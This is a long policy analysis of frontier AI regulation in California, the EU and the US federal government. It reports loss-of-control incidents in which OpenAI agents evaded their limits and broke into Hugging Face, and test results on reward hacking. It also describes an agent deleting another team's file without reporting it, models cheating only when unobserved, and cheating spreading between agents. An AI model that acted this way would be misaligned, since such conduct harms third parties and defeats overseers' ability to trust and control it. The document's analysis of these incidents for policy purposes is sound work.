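The public doesn't know what companies have reported under SB 53. Reports go to the emergency office, which doesn't have to publish anonymised totals until 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". Mission Local found that the law also did not cover the incidents at Anthropic and Meta, or an earlier one in May in which OpenAI's agents took over a German website.

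No penalty under SB 53 is publicly known. In February a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model the company had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance". Enforcement also needs staff who understand the technology. When Hirst and Hossain described the new law in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, the attorney general, Rob Bonta, was still planning to hire an AI expert.

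Bonta's November lawsuit against OpenAI shows what legal powers beyond the reporting law could add. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. It alleges that OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The reporting law had not produced that figure, but an investigation did. But Bonta also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, its own blog posts and redacted messages. If so, even a state with these powers can have trouble getting evidence from a company that resists.

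### The dispute over evidence-based policy

Newsom's demand for evidence is part of a wider dispute among researchers. Rishi Bommasani and 19 co-authors, among them all three leaders of California's expert group, made the case for evidence in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in *Science* in July 2025. In outline, they argue as follows:

1. Rules work better when they rest on scientific understanding than when they rest on hype.
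2. The evidence about many AI risks is thin.
3. Governments can improve it through policy, for example by encouraging tests before release, requiring disclosure, tracking harms and protecting outside researchers from legal threats.
4. Governments should therefore use the evidence they have and adopt policies that produce more.

Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell had warned against a stricter version of the idea a few months earlier, in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025):

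1. If governments need strong evidence before they regulate, they will act only on risks that someone has already documented well.
2. The available evidence is lopsided. Companies hold much of it and choose what to publish, and researchers find familiar, measurable harms easier to study than new or diffuse ones.
3. A high standard of evidence will therefore lead governments to neglect some serious risks. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more evidence in order to delay regulation.
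4. The first task of regulation should be to bring evidence to light.

The two papers recommend many of the same measures, and Casper and colleagues list 15 goals for rules that would produce evidence. The papers differ mainly in emphasis. Bommasani and colleagues worry more about rules that ignore the science, and Casper and colleagues about governments that use gaps in it as an excuse.

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both limited what METR could examine or publish, which supports the claim that companies control the evidence. The comparison with tobacco is weaker. By the mid-1960s there was strong evidence that smoking killed people, and tobacco companies disputed it. Nobody has comparable evidence about AI catastrophes, and some of the people who warn about them most loudly run AI companies.

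Bommasani and colleagues' third step did badly in its first test. California passed a law to generate evidence, but as far as the public can tell, it produced almost none about the year's most important incident. The drafting was at fault, because a law with a lower reporting threshold could have worked.

Neither paper's general position settles how much evidence a particular rule needs. One way to judge this is to compare the rule's cost, C, with the loss it might prevent, H. On average, the rule is worth having if its chance of preventing the loss is greater than C/H. Incident reports that cost a company $100,000 a year and might help prevent $1 billion in damage would be worthwhile if their chance of success was above one in 10,000. A rule that cost $500 million in delayed products would need a chance above one in two of preventing the same loss.

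These figures are invented, and nobody can estimate well how likely the worst harms are. Still, rules should not all have to meet the same standard of evidence. Newsom's demand for empirical analysis was easier to justify for SB 1047's power to keep a model off the market than for its incident reports, which would have been a small burden.

### What the year cost and what it gained

Wiener, who was running for Congress, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. The bill's text partly supports him. Its definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, and a critical failure of technical controls, neither of which required an injury. But the incident also had to demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm, so OpenAI's lawyers could have disputed whether this bill applied, too.

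If they had accepted that the bill applied, it would have required a report to the attorney general's office within 72 hours of OpenAI's discovery on 5 July. That deadline would have expired three days before the attack on Hugging Face began. The office probably could not have understood the report and acted on it in three days.

The audits are a stronger argument for the vetoed bill. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have let the state start work on mandatory audits. An auditor that OpenAI was required to hire could have asked about the warnings the company missed in May and June. But the first yearly audits would not have begun until 2026, and some might not have been finished by July.

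A former OpenAI employee estimated that the veto set state policy back by about two years. The delay was closer to one year for the duties in both bills, and METR's time horizon grew roughly sevenfold in that time. The delay for audits and shutdown has lasted more than two years so far.

No catastrophe of the kind SB 1047 described happened in the meantime, so the known losses are information and practice in enforcing such a law. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the eight members of Congress who opposed the bill, told Mission Local that they did not regret doing so, and Khanna still preferred federal rules.

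California also gained an expert report, regular summaries about internal models, and a law the governor was willing to sign. A stricter law might not have lasted. Colorado passed a broad AI Act in 2024, then replaced it in May 2026 with a version based mainly on notices, after xAI and the US Justice Department sued. The privacy group EPIC complained that the new version dropped many safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Colorado abandoned much of its law within two years, which also counts against the premise that rules written in ignorance are hard to repeal.

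The wait did not produce a law based on the trajectory of AI. None of SB 53's duties depends on the length of task a model can complete or how quickly that length is growing. The experts' evidence pointed towards greater risk, yet the legislature passed a weaker law than the one Newsom had vetoed. Wiener's account suggests that politics explains this better than evidence does. He told KQED that he had worked with the governor on a bill "that he would sign".

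### Disclosure as a middle course

SB 53 is a disclosure law. It requires companies to reveal what they do about risk but lets them decide what to do. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) considers such laws the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. They also do fairly well on Collingridge's test, because a state can easily drop a reporting requirement that proves useless.

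Arnold and Llerena propose that companies report serious losses of control even when nobody gets hurt, and tell governments more about unreleased models. They would also let a regulator update the definition of an incident and demand further details. To limit the burden, companies could combine less urgent incidents in periodic reports, and the government would keep trade secrets confidential. These changes would fix most of the gaps that the Hugging Face attack exposed. But disclosure prevents harm only if somebody acts on the information, so a regulator would also need some power to stop the dangers it learned about.

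OpenAI came to agree with part of this. In August it asked California to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company had opposed the law before its own models escaped (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Newsom's office told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated". The state's technology department can recommend changes to which developers the law covers, but only the legislature can make them.

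### New York, Illinois and the federal government

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after changes that brought it close to SB 53. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53. Illinois has since enacted a similar law, SB 315. Arnold and Llerena note that both states use California's definition of a critical safety incident, so a faster deadline would not have helped with an attack that the definition may exclude.

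The Trump administration has tried to stop states from making AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement saying that federal rules can override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. Broadband Breakfast notes that none of the administration's actions is a statute, and EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission can cancel a state law.

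On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It combined a three-year limit on state laws with duties on transparency, incident reports, employee protection and independent verification, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* reports that the leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". The White House had been sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

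In July, Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill drawn from the draft. It would require audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers, and would stop states from adding obligations for developers in those areas. No AI bill had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

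A federal law's effect on the states depends on whether it sets a ceiling or a floor. Under a ceiling, states could not correct a federal definition that turned out to be too narrow, and the faults in California's definition became clear in only seven months. If the doubling time is four months, a three-year ceiling would last for nine doublings. Under a floor, states could still pass stronger rules, though companies would face more variation between states and courts might have to decide which rules count as stronger. In her November summary of the FRONTIER Act, Trahan calls for a floor, and Democrats take control of the House in January 2027.

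## The EU AI Act and the costs of legislating early

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT was released. The proposal sorted AI by its uses. It would have banned a few, such as social scoring by governments, and put strict duties on "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants. It had no chapter on general-purpose models.

Newsom later objected that SB 1047 ignored how people would use a model. The EU had started by regulating particular uses of AI, but when a general-purpose model has a fault, such rules put much of the burden on customers, who can do little about it. The company that trains the model cannot know everything its customers will do with it, and the customers cannot easily see how the company trained it.

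National governments had begun to discuss general-purpose AI in 2021, and they covered it in the joint position they adopted six days after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The European Parliament added duties for the models themselves in June 2023. That autumn, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules on models, partly out of concern for European start-ups. Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

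The AI Act's bans took effect in February 2025. Its duties on general-purpose models followed in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026, when most duties on high-risk systems were also due to start.

### Duties on general-purpose models

The Commission's guidelines define a general-purpose model as one that can generate language and took more than 10^23 calculations to train, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. Providers of such models must document them, summarise the training data and have a policy on copyright.

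Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has it if training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. A provider can contest this, and the Commission can designate smaller models for other reasons, such as how many people use them. Providers of models with systemic risk must:

- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
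- assess and reduce the systemic risks
- report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, without undue delay
- protect the model and the machines it runs on.

These duties are broad, so independent experts wrote a more detailed voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Its safety chapter covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, even if nobody is hurt.

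Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). X signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act, but have to show their compliance in another way.

The Act goes further than American disclosure laws because the Commission can judge whether a company's safety measures are good enough. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists the Commission's powers to demand documents, test models and order changes. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

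### The first four months of enforcement

The duties applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them. The Commission planned to rely on alerts from a panel of scientists during that year, as Bertuzzi (2025) explained in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face three weeks before the Commission could start enforcing the duties.

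Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that OpenAI notified the EU, under the Act, of the attack. But according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. Both can be true if OpenAI notified the EU after announcing the attack publicly.

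Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. It asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Euractiv reports that the office also questioned more than 30 companies about copyright. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another and then fine the company.

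On 11 September a Commission spokesman said it was time for providers to "get their house in order" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). On 9 October the scientific panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. The panel's 60 members include Bengio and Hobbhahn, so the Commission can call on expertise that few legislatures have.

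The Commission is also investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026).

It is unclear whether the Act covers those incidents. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and Constantin reports that lawyers think this exemption covers the companies' tests. That argument is strongest for the unreleased prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack. But the Commission can point out that the Act requires providers to assess systemic risks from a model's development as well as its use, that the exemption does not extend to tests in real-world conditions, and that the other model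 in the attack, GPT-5.6 Sol, is available to customers.

The AI Office is small for this work. Soares reports that it has 145 staff, of whom 34 work on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff, subject to the 2027 budget. In October, the Commission was still drafting procedural rules. Under the draft, each of six investigative steps would restart the five-year time limit for imposing a fine, up to ten years in total (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). That would give the AI Office more time for slow cases, but companies may replace a model many times before such a case ends.

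By early December the Commission had not announced any fines or recalls involving general-purpose models under the Act. Four months is too short to call that a failure, but the Act's strongest powers remain untested.

### The digital omnibus and its reasons

In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk AI systems, in a bill known as the "digital omnibus" on AI. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, had earlier opposed a delay and pressed for standards to be ready on time, according to MLex's *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*. The table shows the dates in the final law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

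| Rule | Original date | Final date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on high-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties on high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-made content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI systems that make abusive sexual images | None | 2 December 2026 |

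The main reason was that technical standards were late. The Act requires, for example, that a high-risk system have an appropriate level of accuracy, and a standard would specify how to measure it. A company that follows an approved standard can presume that it complies with the law. Without a standard, the company has to interpret the requirement itself and may have to redo the work later.

Many national governments were late too. Member states had until August 2025 to tell the Commission which authority would be the contact point for supervision, but by March 2026 only eight of the 27 had done so.

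The delay will also leave more systems outside the law permanently. The European Parliament and Council kept an exemption for high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly or public authorities use them. A hiring tool first sold in 2027 can therefore be exempt from duties it would have had to meet under the original date.

The omnibus postponed the high-risk rules, which were in the proposal from the start, but not the duties on general-purpose models, which legislators had added last. One likely reason is that experts wrote the code of practice for general-purpose models in less than a year, whereas the standards bodies still had not finished the standards for high-risk systems two years after the Act entered into force.

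### What is known about the cost

The European Parliament and Council call the compliance burden "heavier than expected" and warn that keeping the old dates could raise costs significantly. The omnibus gives no figures for either claim. Missing standards plausibly raise costs, but nobody has yet measured what the high-risk duties cost in practice, because the omnibus that postponed them took effect six days before the first were due. Any costs so far come from preparation and uncertainty.

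In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, predicted that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. Researchers who had worked on the cost study behind that estimate objected that the think tank had applied the costs of high-risk systems far too widely. The forecast also came before legislators added the rules on general-purpose models.

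Europe's low investment in AI is not good evidence against the Act either, because Europe was already behind the United States before the Commission proposed the Act. A sound test would compare companies whose products the Act covers with similar companies whose products it does not, before and after the duties begin. The postponement has delayed that test until at least 2028, and has also delayed any evidence of the benefits, such as fewer people unfairly rejected for jobs.

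### What European experts expected in 2024

*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of what specialists expected in the months before the Act entered into force. It reports a Policy Delphi, a survey in which experts answer questions in several rounds. The method is meant to reveal where and why experts disagree, whereas a conventional Delphi tries to bring them to agreement.

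The researchers invited 203 people, and 29 took part in at least one of two rounds. The first round had 22 respondents: eight academics, seven people from think tanks and other nonprofits, five EU policymakers and two people from industry. The second had 19, including 12 from the first. Respondents rated statements on a five-point scale and could explain their answers.

| Statement | Likely | Neutral | Unlikely |
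|---|---|---|---|
| AI will develop too fast for governments to keep up in the next ten years | 81% | 18% | 0% |
| The Act's risk-based approach will prove future-proof | 34% | 43% | 24% |
| EU rules will hinder innovation and lead companies, investors and workers to go elsewhere | 19% | 36% | 46% |

The answers on innovation are weak evidence against the critics. The 19% amounts to four people, and only two respondents worked in industry. The statement also combined two claims, so someone who expected the rules to slow companies down but not drive them abroad might have called it unlikely. And nobody in mid-2024 could yet judge the Act by its results.

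The answers about speed are more useful, because even a group that mostly favoured regulation expected governments to fall behind. In the second round, 84% said that having enough staff and money for enforcement was important for keeping the rules up to date, and 78% said the same about the Commission's power to amend them. Fewer stressed the law's wording, such as a technology-neutral definition of AI. One respondent expected the Act's success to depend more on "the performance of European institutions" than on its text.

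### Whether the early start helped

Critics can point out that the 2021 proposal left out the kind of AI that soon mattered most, and that the EU postponed much of the rest of the Act before it took effect. This supports the premise that rules written in ignorance don't work as intended. But late standards and understaffed authorities would also have hampered a law written in 2024, so they are better evidence that the Act's deadlines were unrealistic than that it came too early.

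Supporters can reply that legislators could add general-purpose models to an existing bill. If the Commission had waited for ChatGPT before proposing the bill, and every later step had taken as long as it did, the duties on these models would have begun in March 2027 instead of August 2025, and enforcement would have begun in 2028.

That estimate of 19 months is probably too high, because a bill about models alone might have passed faster. In California, less than two years passed between the introduction of SB 1047 and the date SB 53 took effect, even though SB 1047 was vetoed. The EU's duties on models began five months before California's, but California could impose fines seven months before the Commission could. China's rules on public generative AI services took effect before either, in August 2023. Starting early did help Europe, but mainly by giving it stronger powers than California,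 since its lead in time was small.

### Which parts were easy to revise

The EU has also shown that it can change the Act quickly. The omnibus took about eight months from proposal to law, compared with 39 for the original Act. This counts against the premise that early rules are hard to repeal, though postponing a duty is easier than agreeing on a new one. The change also came so late that companies had to prepare for both the original and the postponed dates.

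Some parts of the Act can change without a new law. The Commission can raise or lower the threshold of 10^25 calculations and add high-risk uses, unless the European Parliament or the national governments object within three months, a period they can extend to six. Collingridge's dilemma is a reason to want this kind of flexibility, which is useful here because the threshold doesn't count computing done after training. Experts can also update the code of practice, and the omnibus removed a formal step for approving it.

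Dates and bans are harder to change. The Act set a fixed date for the high-risk duties before the standards companies needed were written. The Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed starting the duties only once the Commission had confirmed that standards and other support were ready, with a final deadline in case they were not. Legislators again chose fixed dates, which are easier for companies to plan around. But if the standards are still missing in December 2027, the EU will have to either enforce the duties without them or postpone the duties again.

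The exemption for research and testing is also written into the law itself. If the courts decide that it covers the 2026 break-ins, closing the gap would require new legislation. The Commission could not do it by lowering the compute threshold or revising the code.

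## The argument that safety research should come before rules

EU legislators wrote duties for high-risk AI before anyone had written the technical standards that companies needed, and then had to postpone the duties. People who want research before rules would have scientists first establish which dangers are real, how to measure them and which safeguards work. Legislators would then turn the findings into law. Companies would keep developing AI in the meantime, whereas putting safety research before new capabilities would make them wait.

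Few prominent writers argue that all rules should wait for safety research. Nearly all of those who come closest to this view accept some rules now, so the debate is mostly about which rules need more research first.

### What legislators would need to know

Suppose a legislature wants to keep AI agents that cheat too often off the market. To write a workable rule, it needs to answer five questions:

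1. What counts as cheating?
2. Which test measures how often an agent cheats?
3. Does the test result predict what the agent will do in ordinary use?
4. What rate is low enough?
5. Can developers reach that rate, and at what cost?

If the test doesn't predict behaviour in use, the rule will reward companies for passing the test without protecting anyone. If developers can't reach the required rate, the rule becomes a ban the legislature didn't intend. Research could answer all of these questions except the fourth, which also depends on how much risk people will accept.

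Researchers have listed the open questions about AI risks in general. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of a meeting of more than 100 people from 11 countries. Its successor, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and Galeev, 2026), has contributors from 13 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. It is a scientific agenda rather than a policy proposal, but it sorts the questions by policy area.

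| Area | What is still missing |
|---|---|
| Child safety and sexual images | Mainly shared standards, wider adoption and safeguards that survive later changes to a model; the science is fairly mature |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Studies of how much a model adds to an attacker's abilities, and practical limits for unacceptable risk |
| AI agents in the economy | Tests that match reliability in real use, and tests of many agents working together |
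| Open-weight models | Ways to remove dangerous knowledge that nobody can easily train back in |
| Loss of control | Tests that still work when a model recognises them, and clear red lines |

The case for waiting is therefore weak for sexual images, where the main obstacle is that companies don't use what researchers already know. It is much stronger for loss of control, because a legislator who set a limit today would have no reliable way to measure whether a model exceeded it.

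The executive summary of the 2026 edition gives no dates by which researchers might have answers, and the list of research areas is growing. The 2025 edition covered assessing risk, developing safer systems and controlling them after release. The 2026 edition added preparing society for failures and misuse, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough.

Some research also goes out of date quickly while capabilities keep doubling. A good method of filtering dangerous material out of training data may work on next year's models, but a measurement of what one model can do is a poor guide to what its successor can do. Anyone who asks legislators to wait should therefore name a date or a finding that would be enough to justify acting. Otherwise the wait has no end, which was also the problem with Newsom's request for a trajectory analysis.

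### AI as normal technology

The fullest case for patience is *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, compare AI with electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades.

They separate inventing AI methods from developing products, deciding to use those products, and the slower changes in firms, habits and laws that make them useful. Each stage has its own limit on how fast it can happen. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, because their owners had to redesign buildings and working practices to suit electric power. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

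If harm also depends on use, society can study the risks as they appear. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) makes the role of use central to its thesis, arguing that benefits and risks arise "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed". Faster progress in the laboratory would then matter much less to legislators than METR's chart suggests.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish uncertainty that research can resolve from uncertainty that it can reduce much less. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the question. More observation would do much less to settle the chance of a nuclear war. They put catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI acts against its developer's intentions and causes a disaster, in the first group. The true risk may be zero, and research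 could help to find out. But the astronomers knew when the asteroid would arrive and had seven years to measure its path. Nobody has a comparable date for AI, so the analogy supports doing the research but doesn't show that there is time to wait for the results.

Another objection to early restrictions is political. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that others can reasonably reject. In their experience, many scholars opposed California's SB 1047 for this reason. They oppose licences for building powerful AI and bans on open-weight models because they think these measures would concentrate power in a few companies and leave society with a single line of defence.

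They would rather build resilience, which means acting before harm occurs in order to limit the damage when it does. Against AI-written phishing emails, for example, they recommend better email filters and browser warnings, not limits on what a model can write. They also accept several kinds of rules now:

- transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems
- incident reports
- protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers
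- regulation of dangerous uses as they arise, like the curbs on automated trading after the "flash crash" of 2010.

The law review site Jotwell notes that their argument doesn't apply to laws on present harms, such as deepfakes and lost jobs. They ask for research first only for rules that restrict who may build or release powerful models.

The evidence since 2025 supports Narayanan and Kapoor's economics more than their view of safety. Unemployment is still low and the signs of higher productivity are faint, as one would expect if diffusion is slow. But they also assume that companies will quickly catch dangerous behaviour. They imagine a robot that, told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible, ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips, and they expect its owners to shut it down immediately and redesign it. But OpenAI staff noticed in May 2026 that agents were evading their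 limits, and in July the company restarted its hacking tests four days before the agents attacked Hugging Face.

In September 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan responded to the break-ins in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, taking what they call a middle ground between cybersecurity specialists and AI safety researchers. One could defend the original thesis by saying that an agent with tools and a route to the internet is already deployed, even if it has no customers. Hugging Face's detection of the attack would then count as an example of resilience. But under that definition, rules for deployment would have to cover a company's own tests.

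The two also admit in a footnote to their 2025 guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself. They doubt that even self-improvement would produce superintelligence, because many of the limits on AI are outside the system and better software can't remove them. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has nearly doubled in speed. That is far from refuting them, but it concerns self-improvement, which they named as the greatest threat to their view.

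### Regulating uses and not research

During the debate over SB 1047, Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep learning team, compared an AI model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He argued that the motor's maker can't ensure that every machine containing it is safe, so the law should regulate the machines rather than the motor. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in October 2023 that regulating AI research and development would be counterproductive. He considered the debate about existential risk premature until somebody had a design for a system that could learn as well as a cat.

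Neither objects to laws against harmful applications, and the Take It Down Act shows that such laws can pass quickly. But comparing AI to a motor works badly when a model can choose its own targets, which no motor can do. LeCun's cat comparison is also a doubtful test of danger, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so without any such breakthrough.

In *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, MacCarthy and Beier (2026) point out that use-based rules would have missed the summer's break-ins, which happened during testing. They cite a report that companies are investigating tens of thousands of cases in which AI experiments went wrong. They want policymakers to oversee the writing of science-based protocols for such experiments, so research and regulation would proceed together.

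Supporters of use-based rules can answer that breaking into another company's computers is already illegal, and that OpenAI now faces lawsuits. But a lawsuit comes after the break-in, and it may deter the next company only if that company can foresee what its agents will do.

Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, regards the apocalyptic warnings of AI company leaders as misdirection, because the leaders present themselves as passive witnesses to a danger that someone else should prevent. This is a reason to distrust their forecasts, but it does little to justify delaying rules, because a legislature can reasonably ask more of companies if they are less helpless than they suggest.

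### One model cheats in 0.8% of runs, another in 62.8%

On 1 December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched a public record of its safety tests. One test measures reward hacking, which means fooling the check on a task instead of doing the task properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. In one run, an agent asked to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

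The figures below come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
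| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX's AI division | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small gaps in this table mean little. Each score is an average over 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%. The difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 could therefore come from a single scenario. Gemini 3.8 Flash must have cheated in at least 16 of the 25 scenarios.

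The best scores support the case for research first. No law sets a maximum rate of cheating, yet OpenAI brought the rate below 1% on this test four months after its agents attacked Hugging Face. But senators, European regulators and California's attorney general were all asking questions at the time. The result is good evidence that developers can reduce cheating, but weaker evidence that they would without the threat of legal consequences.

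The worst scores fit this argument less well. Google offers models that score 8.0% and 62.8%, so a lack of knowledge at the company can't fully explain the worse one. Google may have applied its newer methods only to newer models, or spent less on safety training for a cheaper one. The 2026 Singapore Consensus similarly concludes that many AI incidents were "preventable with existing methods", and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability.

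A regulator could use such a spread to set a limit without forecasting, by requiring every developer to come close to what the best developers already achieve. Environmental law often works this way. Such a limit would settle the fourth and fifth of the legislature's questions about cheating agents, but the regulator would still need a test that predicts how agents behave in use.

### The evaluation gap

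The evaluation gap is the difference between how an AI system performs in tests and how it behaves in use. It existed before chatbots. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool had seemed accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. That was an excellent clue in old records, but it didn't help a doctor who had not yet made the diagnosis.

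AI agents can find such clues for themselves. NIST, the US standards agency, describes "solution contamination", in which an agent solves a test task with information it would not have in the real situation. The score then overstates what the agent can do. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them, even by accident.

Definitions differ as well. UK AISI counts an agent as cheating if it goes outside the scope of its task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. AISI treats its counts as minimum estimates because its automated monitor may miss some cases. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five leading models AISI tested in cybersecurity exercises cheated. When testers asked the models about the cheating afterwards, the models said it was wrong less than half the time. OpenAI's and Anthropic's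 models look much better in Gray Swan's everyday scenarios. Both results can be right because the models, tasks and definitions differ, but a law would have to choose one test.

Training can widen the gap. If a developer penalises a model each time a test catches it cheating, the model may learn not to cheat, or only not to cheat when a test seems likely. Its score will be the same either way. Private test items prevent a model from memorising the answers, but not from recognising that the situation is artificial. This matters more because cheating can spread to other behaviour. InternetUA describes an Anthropic study from August in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to worse misconduct.

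A good score for one agent may also be a poor guide to how agents behave in a group. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so most of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat. When the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated too, and 34% still did when an AI reviewer had rejected it. The habit carried over to new problems. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

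Vaid also connected agents in networks of 256. Among those with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Gray Swan's figure of 0.8% comes from single runs, so it can't show how the same model would behave among 1,200 agents with a message board.

All this supports one important argument for putting research first, which is that a law making a particular test score the condition for release could entrench a bad test and give companies a strong reason to train for it. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that better tests would let policymakers decide faster and with more confidence. It recommends testing throughout a system's life, including after release. But researchers can only compare test results with real behaviour if they have records of that behaviour, and the companies hold most of those records.

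### How much effort goes into safety research

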